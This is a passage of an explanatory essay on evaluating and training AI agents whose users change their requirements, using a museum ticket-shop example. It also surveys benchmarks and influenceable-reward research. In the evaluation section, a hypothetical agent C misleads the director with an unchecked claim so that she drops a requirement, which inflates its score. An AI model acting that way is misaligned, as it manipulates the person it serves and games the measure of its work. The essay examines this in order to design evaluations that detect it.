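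Another simple method is for the agent to keep a short specification file that lists the requirements currently in force, editing it after each change and reading it before each stage of work. Compaction doesn't touch the file, and the director can open and correct it. The agent can delete the calendar from the file so that it no longer reads two conflicting instructions there, as long as an older copy or a list of withdrawn items preserves the history. But the agent must remember to update the file, and a mistaken edit affects every later step.

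Neither Yang and colleagues nor Salle and colleagues tested such a file. Salle and colleagues had the software save the entire history to disk before each compaction, with a note giving its location. This didn't improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But a complete history contains every old instruction as well as every new one, so this result is weak evidence about how a one-page list would perform.

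Restarting from a merged request removes all obsolete work and needs no version store. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it did better than continuation in 11 of the 15 combinations of harness and task, often by only a point or so. Restarting suits the email greeting, which the agent can rewrite in a minute. For the whole shop, the agent would have to start over after each of the director's three messages, and the new build might differ in details she had already approved. A wrong merge would also spoil everything built from it, so restarting needs an accurate record as much as patching does.

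### What the agent cannot take back

Restoring an old version of the files in the agent's workspace doesn't undo what the agent has done outside it. Suppose that on day two, with the director's approval, the agent emails 30 schools to ask for pupils' birth dates with each group booking. On day three she drops the birth-date field, which is gone in version 4, but the schools are still collecting birth dates because of the email.

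The agent can only compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one. Here it would draft a correction to the schools and ask the director to approve it. If some schools have already replied, it should tell her that the museum now holds birth dates and ask what to do with them, since deleting them goes beyond removing a field. Similarly, a refund returns the visitor's money, but perhaps not the card company's fee, and the visitor has still seen a wrong charge.

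This requires the record to list outside effects, such as emails, payments and published pages, each with the requirement that prompted it. When the director withdraws a requirement, the agent can go through the list and propose a remedy for each effect. The agent should keep the list short by holding such steps back until a review has confirmed the requirement behind them. GitHarness's tests don't cover any of this, because its agents worked in isolated workspaces and could only read from the web.

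An agent can also accidentally repeat an action that affects the outside world. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes agents that send emails and make payments, then wait three days for someone to click "approve" while the programs that run them restart and connections drop. The article is on the blog of a company that sells software for this problem. The usual remedy is durable execution, which *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) explains on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. The software records the result of each step that affects the outside world. After a failure, it runs the program again, skips the steps that have a recorded result and rebuilds the program's state from the record.

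A program may still pay twice if it crashes after a payment goes out but before the software records it, because the restarted program will find no result. To prevent this, the agent can send a unique reference with each payment so that the payment company can ignore a second request with the same reference. *Jarvis* (2026) instead handles repetition inside the system, returning the earlier receipt when an agent repeats an identical call rather than running the call again.

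### Resuming after days of waiting

Prakash's example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. In the meantime the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer. The agent works briefly between these waits.

The first task is to preserve the goal while the agent waits. According to the developer documentation of the internet company Cloudflare, an agent on its platform keeps its saved data and schedules while it sleeps, but loses its timers, open connections and anything held only in working memory. The agent would therefore lose any record of the requirements that it had not saved.

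Durable execution restores what the agent knew before the pause, but Prakash stresses that this doesn't make the agent's next step correct. Suppose the agent finds a payment company that charges 1.4% per ticket and asks the director on Friday to approve it. By the time she agrees on Monday morning, the fee is 1.9%. A program that just continues from its record would sign up at the new price, though she approved the old one. If the agent recorded that she approved the company at up to 1.5%, it can compare the current fee with that limit and ask her again.

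The agent should make the same comparison for files and permissions. A colleague may have updated the price list over the weekend, so the agent should check whether the file has changed since it last read it. The director may also have withdrawn the agent's access to the accounting software. If the agent is locked out, it should ask her about it rather than look for another way in. In *Jarvis*, the software records the state of the conversation when the agent plans an action and compares it with the current conversation before the action runs. If the user has corrected an order number or withdrawn an authorisation in the meantime, the agent has to plan again.

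Sometimes a different agent resumes the work, or the same agent resumes it without its earlier text. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests this by giving an agent the message history and asking it to reconstruct the requirements that were valid just before the new request, accounting for any updates and removals. The agent must cite the messages it relies on and should act only if the evidence points to a single outcome. That is a good rule for a real handover too. If the history doesn't show whether the director approved 50 visitors per slot or just never objected, the agent should ask her before it opens the shop.

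### What carries over to the next project

Some of the director's preferences apply beyond the ticket shop. She may like short progress notes with the open decisions at the top, and she shouldn't have to repeat this when she hands over a new project. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn such preferences. Each of 100 simulated users has three fixed preferences about how the agent should communicate. In each of five subject areas, the user solves 20 problems with the agent, each in a separate session. After every session, the agent writes notes on what it has learned about the user, and it receives them at the start of the next.

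With the notes, Llama-3.3-70B raised the users' success rate from 41.8% to 46.4%. Users had to correct its manner about twice per session instead of three times, and conversations became slightly shorter. Corrections fell fastest within the first five sessions. The weaker Qwen-2.5-7B did not benefit from the notes at first, and its success rate fell by one point. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the method depends on how good the notes are.

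Part of the improvement follows from the simulation's rules, because simulated users make progress only when a reply respects their preferences. A real person can often use a correct answer in a style she dislikes, so the researchers also ran a study with 19 people, who each adopted a set of preferences for three sessions. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with notes and 10 without. But participants found that the agent followed a preference less well from its notes than when they restated it, and that it did poorly at applying preferences across coding, writing and mathematics.

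The preferences in the benchmark stay the same for 20 sessions, and Mehri and colleagues list preferences that change as future work. For the museum, the notes would need the same status column as the record, plus a column for where each preference applies. The director dropped the calendar view because it didn't suit this shop. If the agent stores that as a general dislike of calendars, it may leave the calendar out of the staff rota she asks for next month.

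## Defining success when the goal has moved

A requirement record shows the agent what the director currently wants, but anyone judging the finished shop must also decide whether those are the right requirements to judge it by. The requirements in her first message, those she has at the end and those she would have written with better information can all differ, and the same agents may rank differently under each.

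Three hypothetical agents receive the director's first message, and in each case the lawyer rules out the birth-date field on day three. Agent A builds the four features she first asked for and shows her nothing until it delivers the shop on the third evening. Agent B shows her drafts, which take 90 minutes of her time in total. She drops the calendar view, adds group bookings and wheelchair slots, and gets a shop with everything on her final list. Agent C shows her one draft in a ten-minute review, and she asks for the same changes. But C tells her that school parties hardly ever book online, without checking the museum's telephone log, which records thirty school parties a term. She gives up on group bookings, and C builds the other three features.

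### Five standards and a price for the director's time

Let o be the finished shop and S(o, R) the share of requirements in list R that the shop meets. R₀ is the list in her first request, and R_T is the list she holds at the end. R* is the list she would hold if she knew the relevant facts and nobody had steered her. On evening t, o_t is the shop as it stands and V_t is her satisfaction, from 0 to 1.

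| Standard | Formula |
|---|---|
| The first request | S(o, R₀) |
| The last request | S(o, R_T) |
| Satisfaction at the end | V_T(o) |
| Satisfaction averaged over the project | (1/T) × Σ V_t(o_t) |
| What she would want if informed and not steered | S(o, R*) |

Her satisfaction at the end may not match how fully the shop meets her last request, because she may be content with less than she asked for, or unhappy with a shop that has everything on her list. For simplicity, assume that her satisfaction on any evening is the share of her current list that the shop meets, and that she would want group bookings if she saw the telephone log. R* is then the list that B's director ends with.

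Any of these standards can account for her time by subtracting λ × h from the score, where h is the number of hours she spends on the project and λ is the number of points deducted per hour. The table uses λ = 0.1, so ten hours of her time would reduce a perfect shop's score to zero.

| Standard | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last request, or satisfaction at the end | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
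| The same, less her time | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Informed and not steered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| The same, less her time | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The averages need a few more assumptions. On the first evening, each agent has finished timed tickets and card payment, two of the four requirements, and scores 0.5. On the second, A has finished all four and its director has seen nothing to change her mind, so A scores 1.0. B and C have both added the birth-date field. B now meets three of its director's five requirements (0.6), and C meets three of its director's four (0.75). The third evening's scores are the ones for the last request. C has the highest average because it talked its director out of a wish, which made her list easier to meet. B loses points on the second day because it brought out a wish that it had not yet fulfilled.

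A's score of 0.5 on the last request depends on when the evaluator records the director's list. An hour before she sees the finished shop, her list contains timed tickets, card payment and the calendar view, and A meets all three. Once she sees the shop, she asks for the same changes as the other two directors. Judging by the list just before delivery would therefore reward an agent for hiding its work until the end.

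The formula S also does not penalize unwanted extras. An agent that built all six features the director ever mentioned would score 1.0 on every list, even though the lawyer has told her that the shop must not collect birth dates. An evaluator can fix this by turning withdrawn features into prohibitions. If R* also includes "no calendar view" and "no birth-date field", A meets two of the six requirements, B meets all six and C meets five.

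Under the informed standard, B takes 80 more minutes of the director's time than C and delivers an extra quarter of the shop. B therefore scores higher as long as the deduction for each hour of her time is less than about 0.19 points. Above that, C scores higher, although it misled her. Deducting points for her time accounts for the trouble an agent causes but not for whether it was honest.

Counting effort can also change how real agents rank. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues calculate an efficiency score by multiplying the share of requirements an agent met on each task by the share of its budget it had left. GPT-6.1 Sol met fewer requirements than Claude Opus 5.5 but had a higher efficiency score, 0.477 against 0.448, because it averaged 25 steps per task instead of 44. The budget counts the agent's steps but not the user's time.

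### Why asking the user at the end is not enough

Asking the director whether she is happy with the shop is the most natural way to judge it, but an unreliable one, because people often miss what is wrong with an agent's result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people using a web agent, ten of twelve completed attempts at a task involving aquarium prices were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants noticed.

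In a second round, twelve employees of a large technology firm judged finished results. When they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized 39% of wrong results as wrong, and some trusted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. When they saw a list of the requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, and the groups were small. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Even so, the director would probably judge her shop more accurately with such a list beside it than by clicking through the pages.

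In the first round, participants' requests also did not fully define success in advance. Several participants changed their goals when they saw results, for instance by adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. Three people noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. In a different task, one of these three received five of six relevant recipes and called that "probably good enough". The researchers had to choose a standard themselves, and they counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else.

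### When the agent helps to write its own target

C's perfect score on the last request came partly from changing the request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person by a "cognitive state" θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates an AI system's actions. Those actions can change θ as well as the world, and she may rate the same action differently after θ changes. If no single course of action is best for every version of her that could result, the designer has to choose which version's ratings count.

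They compare eight such choices. In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating that a person in state θ gives step t, and each sum runs over all steps up to the last, H.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Can lock in her first wishes |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Permits any influence that leaves her easy to please |
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t) | Rewards changing her early to raise later ratings |
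| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), with θ* the "correct" version | Someone has to choose θ* |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the versions likely without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on what she would have wanted anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t), provided that θ develops as it would without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
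| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t) for the current step only | Keeps influence that pays off at once, and limits the system's abilities |
| ParetoUD | Every version must rate the system at least as highly as no system, and no other such system may be better for one version and at least as good for the rest | Often only inaction qualifies |

The first request corresponds to the initial reward, and the last request and satisfaction at the end both correspond to the final reward. Average satisfaction corresponds to the real-time reward, and the informed standard to the privileged reward. The match is loose because Carroll and colleagues add up ratings of every step, while four of the museum standards apply only to the finished shop.

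In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises real-time reward converts him. Maximising the final reward converts him even if there is only one step, because only the converted Bob's rating counts. Maximising the initial reward protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system must keep him one and win him back if he drifts away.

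Even optimizing for the initial reward can push people away from what they first wanted. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him even though his own ratings stay negative. Similarly, a museum's agent might push through the director's first plan because she wanted it on Monday, though she has regretted it since Tuesday.

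Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on someone by comparing how her wishes develop with and without it. By this definition, B influences the director as much as C does, since without B's drafts she might never have thought of wheelchair slots. A rule against all influence would leave only A. The natural shifts reward also favors A. Without an agent, the director would have kept her first list until the lawyer removed the birth-date field, and by that three-item list, A scores 1.0 and B and C each score 0.67. An agent that helps someone find out what she wants has to influence her, so the useful distinction is between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

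ParetoUD does better here than its reputation for caution suggests, because it eliminates one of the three agents. B scores at least as high as C on every list and higher on R*, so C is ruled out. A and B remain because A scores higher on the first list and B on the last. If the director's time counts, though, C is no longer clearly worse than B, since it saved her 80 minutes.

Making the system plan over a shorter or longer period doesn't solve the problem either. If a person's ratings after a change would stay higher than anything the system could earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead gains by causing the change. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. C's director is a small example, since the system benefits from her shorter list on every later evening. Some influence, such as clickbait, works only in the short run, getting a click today but reducing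 trust tomorrow. A system that plans just one step ahead would keep using it.

They conclude that a designer must either accept a system that rarely acts or decide which influence is legitimate. Formal structure alone may not be enough to decide this, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose C had truthfully told the director that group bookings would delay the opening by a month. She might still have dropped them, and all the scores on her last request would be the same. The two cases differ in whether the advice was true and whether she could check it, which the formula leaves out.

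The paper's examples are deliberately small, and their conflicts depend on the ratings the researchers chose. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how the person's wishes change and what "doing nothing" would mean. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge.

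### Whose wishes should count

The philosophical question behind the formulas is older than AI agents. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should decide when she expects her values to change and her decision will affect how they change. He proposes that she treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like a group making a joint choice. She gives each self a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted average of their values:

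U(o) = w₀ × S(o, R₀) + w₁ × S(o, R*), with w₀ + w₁ = 1

This simplified version for the museum includes only the first director and the informed director. At equal weights, A and B both score 0.75 and C scores 0.625. B wins when the informed director has more than half the weight.

Someone has to choose the weights, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The selves' values also have to share a scale, so that half a shop means as much to one as to the other. The share of requirements met provides such a scale only by assuming that a given share is worth the same to both selves.

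The museum case also may not involve two selves at all. The director probably wanted to sell tickets, welcome visitors and obey the law throughout, and she dropped the birth-date field because she learned something about the law. The Monday director has no competing interest that deserves half the weight, and would most likely welcome the lawyer's advice. If a list changes because someone has learned more about how to reach the same goal, the later list should replace the earlier one. Because θ combines beliefs with preferences, Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't separate this case from a real change in what she cares about.

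Later wishes don't always deserve priority. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She had foreseen the later wish and ruled it out. The director could do something similar by telling the agent on day one to accept no new features after Wednesday noon, because the opening date is fixed. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model can't directly represent wishes about one's own future wishes. In practice, an agent can ask for such a rule at the start and enter it in the requirement record.

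Philosophers still disagree about which changes in a person's values are legitimate. One test, based on Fourati and colleagues' definition of manipulation, is whether the person can still notice and resist being steered. C fails that test because it made a claim it hadn't checked to someone with no reason to doubt it. B's drafts pass more easily, because the director can see them and object. But if every draft had the same gap, her final list would have it too, and B's 1.0 would be too high.

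### What the benchmarks judge against

Most benchmarks avoid these questions by fixing the target before the test begins. In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues require every set of messages to add up to the original task with its original answer. They describe their interruptions as informational, meaning that the interruptions don't invalidate the agent's earlier progress. In SWE-INTERACT, Raghavendra and colleagues score the program with the original task's checks, regardless of how the simulated developer reveals the requirements. In ProgSpec, Song and colleagues define the target as an "idealized, fixed" set of requirements, which human annotators approximate.

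In such tests, R_T and R* are the same list, and an agent can't shorten it by persuading the user to drop an item. The user's messages may sound like changes of mind, but they reveal pieces of an answer the researchers already had, so these benchmarks measure how agents cope with late disclosure. C would get no credit for its behaviour, because the simulated user's withdrawn wish would stay in the answer key, but the benchmarks also can't show how often agents behave like C.

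ProgSpec's scoring, which gives latent requirements triple weight, does apply to the museum example. If group bookings and wheelchair slots count as latent, R* is worth 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 points. B gets all 8, C gets 5 (0.63) and A gets 2 (0.25). The ranking is the same as under the plain share, but the weighting penalizes ignoring later requirements much more heavily.

Some benchmarks change the goal during a task. In SWE-Shift, Huang and colleagues judge a run whose requirements changed by the updated requirements. Success can also include cleaning up the effects of earlier work. In one case, a cancellation arrived after the agent's work had affected something outside the project. The agent compensated for that effect, as the record showed, but the run still failed the checks on the workspace.

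*EgoUseBench* (2026) gives the clearest formal account of success under a changing goal. Its agents carry out browser tasks while the first-person video stream and the user's requests change. The paper uses x for the current state of the website and G for the set of final states that would satisfy the user. A new request can change G while x stays the same, so a shopping cart that was correct a minute ago can become wrong. The run succeeds if the final state belongs to the current G. Because G is a set, it can include several correct results, unlike a single answer key.

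The remaining exceptions are partial. In AppWorld-UL, when the user's first goal turns out to be impossible, Chen and colleagues replace the test with one for the alternative the user then chooses. Zhang and colleagues score DynaRev by the requirements still active at the end, but they built its tasks by splitting up fixed goals. In AgentChangeBench (2025), each customer-service task has an ordered list of goals, such as checking transactions and then disputing one, and the simulated customer moves to the next after about four messages or a helpful answer. This tests whether the agent notices a new topic, but the old goal is usually still worth finishing.

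*ACCORD* comes closest to the informed standard. Its score is the average satisfaction of all the user's preferences, including those she forms only if the agent mentions the right feature. If the agent never mentions carbon-fibre plates, it loses the point even though the runner goes away content. It may earn part of a point for a preference on which she would compromise, and a full point for an agreed second choice when the first is unavailable. However, the researchers wrote every preference beforehand and don't measure how frustrated the user becomes along the way.

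In all these exceptions, someone other than the agent decides in advance how the goal can change. None includes a user whom the agent could mislead into wanting less, so none would detect C.

### Counting the corrections

Two agents can deliver equally good programs while one of them needs far more supervision. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report both the quality of the program and the supervision the agent needed. They started with 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and kept 109 in which they could restore the original code, identify a clear aim and check the outcome. The collection by Baumann and colleagues supplied 48 of the 109.

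For each task, a language model plays the original developer. After each turn by the agent, the model reads a summary of what the agent has done. It can then ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask for a check of something outside the code, or stay silent. Its instructions set conditions for each message based on the recorded session, so an agent that gets something right the first time doesn't receive the complaint that the original agent did. Four annotators compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

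A second model scores the finished program against a list of weighted goals, which the researchers freeze before any agent attempts the task. The list describes behaviour, so two different programs can both earn full marks, and it includes requirements that the developer added along the way. A run passes if it earns at least 0.85 of the weight. The researchers then label every message from the simulated developer and calculate:

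User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A user message adds 1 point to the agent's penalty if it says the work is wrong, incomplete or off track (a correction), and 0.2 points if it only hints at doubt (a nudge). New requests, real questions, approvals and background information add nothing. In the museum's case, "please add wheelchair slots" would add nothing, and "I told you yesterday to drop the calendar" would add a full point. If the messages are labeled correctly, the measure therefore distinguishes a user who changes the goal from one who has to repeat it.

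| Model | Runs that passed | Both of two runs passed | User Correction per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Models that passed more often tended to need fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92 between passing and User Correction across seven models. That is a small sample, and part of the correlation follows from the design, since the simulated developer complains when the work goes wrong. The pattern also fails in the middle of the table, where GLM-5.1 passed less often than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly fewer corrections. Most of these models now have successors.

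The frozen list has its own faults. The original developers' finished code passed only about 78% of the time. Roughly a third of the goals it missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show. The simulated developer conveyed only about 71% to 74% of the original requests, by a weighted count. Some of the rest may have been unnecessary because the agent had already met them, but an agent could also lose points for a request it never received.

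Counting messages is a crude way to measure the user's effort. By this measure, B's 90 minutes of reviews would not count against B if the director only approved drafts and added wishes, and C's ten minutes would not count against C. Wu and colleagues say that their design works best with clear goals and measurable results, and covers open-ended tasks only in a limited way. Their filter removes sessions without a clear aim, where the choice of standard matters most.

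### Can a fixed outcome still serve?

Several arguments favour judging all work against a target fixed at the start. A fixed target makes agents comparable and stops an evaluator from adjusting the criteria to fit a result, and Wu and colleagues freeze their lists for that reason. It also removes an agent's most direct reason to talk users out of something they want, since a shorter list would earn no extra credit. The sceptic about preference construction holds that most apparent changes are late disclosures of what the user already wanted. If so, a careful evaluator could recover the original target. Finally, a paying client needs to know what counts as delivery.

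If the museum's agents are scored against the director's first request, A wins by ignoring everything she learned, and B gets no credit for the hours it spends on her new wishes. A fixed target also gives an agent no reason to show her a draft, since any new requests she made in response would earn no credit. Fixed targets work for jobs such as transcribing a recording, but they fail to the extent that the user learns something from seeing the work.

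Building contracts offer a compromise. When a client wants something new, client and builder sign a change order, which states the new work and its price. An agent and a user could likewise agree on a new definition of success at each checkpoint. If L_k is the list they agree for stage k, o_k the work at the end of that stage and K the number of stages, the score is:

U = (1/K) × Σ S(o_k, L_k)

Suppose B and the director agree on timed tickets and a calendar view for day one. B delivers both and scores 1.0 for the stage. The director then drops the calendar, and they agree on card payment and group bookings for day two. The calendar no longer counts as a failure, because B built it while she wanted it, and ignoring her correction on day two would now lower B's score. The target can change only between stages. The director must still judge the whole shop at the end, because parts built in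 three successful stages may not work together.

The compromise doesn't stop C, which would persuade the director to shorten the list at the checkpoint and then meet the shorter list in full. Frequent agreement may even help such an agent, because each meeting is another chance to negotiate. C can also raise its score by adding wishes. If it suggests three trivial features and the director accepts them, its score against R* plus those features rises from 3/4 to 6/7, or 0.86, even though she still can't sell tickets to school parties.

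One remedy uses the column in the requirement record that shows who proposed each change. If the director withdraws a requirement on the agent's advice and this reduces the agent's work, the requirement stays in the score until someone else confirms the reason. A colleague could check the telephone log in a minute. The log shows school parties, contrary to what C told the director, so C scores 3/4. This matches the score under the informed standard, but nobody has to guess what the director would have wanted. If the log showed no school parties, the requirement would drop out and C would score 3/3. Similarly, features that the agent suggested could earn credit only if the director ranks them as important without the agent's help.

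This rule could discourage honest advice to do less, which is often valuable. An agent that loses points until someone confirms its advice might keep quiet while the director orders something she doesn't need. Evaluators could limit the problem by checking only withdrawals that are large or hard to reverse. They would also need a person or a second system that doesn't share the agent's incentive to shorten the list, which a museum with a small staff may not have.

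Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes should count. A good architect also changes what her clients want, but they can usually tell afterwards whether she informed them or wore them down, because they can ask other architects, see other houses and talk to past customers. The director has one agent, which writes the drafts, the progress notes and the record by which she will judge it, so she needs at least one check that doesn't come from the agent.

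## Training agents for unfinished and changing goals

Whether an agent guesses or asks depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Kim and colleagues note that common training methods assume the first request contains every important detail. If a detail is missing, a lucky guess can get full marks, while a question gets none because nobody is there to answer it.

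Suppose the agent has to decide whether the museum's timed tickets fix only the arrival time or also the departure time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the right shop and 0 for the wrong one. The table shows the average reward when the agent is 70% or 95% sure of its best guess, assuming the director can answer a question.

| What the agent does | 70% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.70 | 0.95 |
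| Asks, and the score covers only that reply | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and the score covers the finished shop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a price of 0.1 per question | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the score covers only the reply, guessing always scores higher than asking, however unsure the agent is. Scoring the finished shop with no penalty for questions makes asking the best choice every time, so the agent learns to pester the director about things it practically knows. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the agent does best to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. The reward can also reflect the stakes. If a wrong shop earns −2 instead of 0, a guess at 95% is worth only 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, so asking, which is worth 0.9, is better again.

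### Scoring a reply by what follows it

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the problem. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a finished function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not request. Another reply asks about such choices first. A judge that rated each reply for helpfulness preferred the finished function. A check of the code gave both replies zero, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply had no code yet.

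Their method lets the model and a simulated user continue the conversation after each reply, then scores the whole exchange:

reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)

Here m is the reply. R adds a score for the final result, measured against a reference solution, to a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the model engaged the user. It subtracts a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text in the conversation. The simulation looks only a few turns ahead to limit computation. With two turns, the question about the text file received a much higher reward than the finished function, because the answer led to a correct program.

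The researchers used these scores to select good conversations for the model to imitate, and to pair better replies with worse ones so that it learned to prefer the better. Some versions continued training on new simulated conversations. The model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, was tested on editing documents, writing programs and solving mathematical problems. One of the best versions wrote correct programs 13.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the untrained model and 11.0% for the untrained model prompted to ask questions. In mathematics, the three figures were 16.5%, 11.0% and 12.5%. The reported average gain of 18.5% is relative to the best untrained set-up; in programming, the gain was two percentage points.

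On a separate set of questions about texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

The penalty on text comes closest to a penalty on questions, but it doesn't suit long projects. If the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a 20-token question incurs 0.002, and a page of draft text incurs fifty times as much. The short question may still burden the museum director more than the page, because it interrupts her. A training reward for multi-day work would need to penalize interruptions and waiting time, as Dong and colleagues' decision rule does with its penalty per question.

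### Rewarding the discovery of wishes

CollabLLM's simulated user has a hidden goal, so a good question can bring it out. In DiscoverLLM, the simulated user can name only wishes that the model's replies have already brought up. Kim and colleagues turned 500 existing works each from creative writing, journalism and drawing into lists of such wishes, then simulated five-turn conversations. Each reply earns:

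reward = newly discovered wishes − length penalty

The penalty applies only to replies above a set length and never exceeds 1. A reply that leads the director to both group bookings and wheelchair slots would earn at least 1 even if it were very long.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate high-scoring conversations, then trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Qwen3-8B was also trained with reinforcement learning in live simulations. Its discovery score was then 45.2% in creative writing and 48.2% in journalism, compared with 39.0% and 41.3% for the same model when it was only prompted to help users discover their wishes. For drawings, the best version gained only two points, and Llama gained nothing in journalism. CollabLLM did worse than its base model in all three areas because it had learned mainly to ask questions, which these users could not answer.

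Imitation training alone made the model offer options and ask questions too often. In creative writing, the untrained Qwen offered a single version at every turn in 91% of three-turn stretches. After imitation training, it did nothing but offer options and ask questions in 43% of them. If an agent did this every day, the director would never get a finished shop. The later stages of training produced a better mix of the two behaviors.

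The gains persisted when other language models played the user, although the wishes still came from the same lists. These lists also prevent the model from earning reward by inventing wishes. With real users and no such list, an agent would earn reward for suggesting trivial features, which is how agent C inflated its score in the museum example.

### Learning which instruction still holds

DiscoverLLM's users never retract anything. Intent-OPSD, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside Intent-Eval, trains a model to follow the requirements that still apply after the user has accepted or rejected a change. It starts with two copies of the same model, a *teacher* that stays fixed and a *student* that learns.

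In the example of the customer who buys four bags and then suggests two, the student reads the whole dialogue, including both numbers and the customer's decision, and starts writing its answer. The teacher reads a single message with the current task, which is two bags if the customer accepted the change and four if she rejected it. At each token of the student's answer, both copies assign probabilities to the next token, and training reduces the difference between their probabilities. The teacher never writes an answer, and the student works without it after training.

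The researchers used only tasks that the teacher could solve in both the original and the changed version, which left 201 to 455 tasks for each combination of model and subject. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B on function calls, programming, database queries and mathematics, and tested them on the separate Intent-Eval tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, to imitate the teacher's correct answers.

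| What the user does | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the task over several messages | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Also clarifies one detail twice | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

The trained models scored 10.81 points higher on average than the untrained ones. They gained the most, about 13 points, in conversations where the user proposed no change. After a rejected proposal they gained 7 points, slightly less than with ordinary fine-tuning, so the gap between the two kinds of conversation widened from 15 points to 21. The training seems to have mostly improved the models' ability to piece a task together from several messages, and to have helped them less with ignoring something the user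 had turned down. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score after a rejected proposal fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

The same four models solve about 85% of these tasks on average when they receive the whole task in one message, so much of the gap remains. Performance improved by 21 points on function calls but far less on programming, and Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to errors in the code itself. The method also doesn't train an agent to repair finished work, because the tasks don't include any. Extending it to projects like the ticket shop would require knowing exactly which requirements were in force at each moment. An accurate requirement record might supply that text for the teacher.

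### Practising with needs that shift over time

In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents for requests that they can't fulfil yet, such as finding a flight below a certain price. The agent sets a reminder, a monitoring program watches for new offers, and the agent decides whether an offer is worth a message to the user. In the harder cases, the user responds to the first suitable offer by changing what she wants. The agent then has to set a new reminder and, after the next update, either report a match or stay silent.

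The training data are 1,052 synthetic dialogues about products, jobs and flights, 261 of them with such a shift. GPT-4.1 generated the situations and played the user, the agent and the two critics that decided which messages to keep. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the dialogues, without using a reward, and tested them on ChronosBench, a set of 216 cases about cars, houses and tickets.

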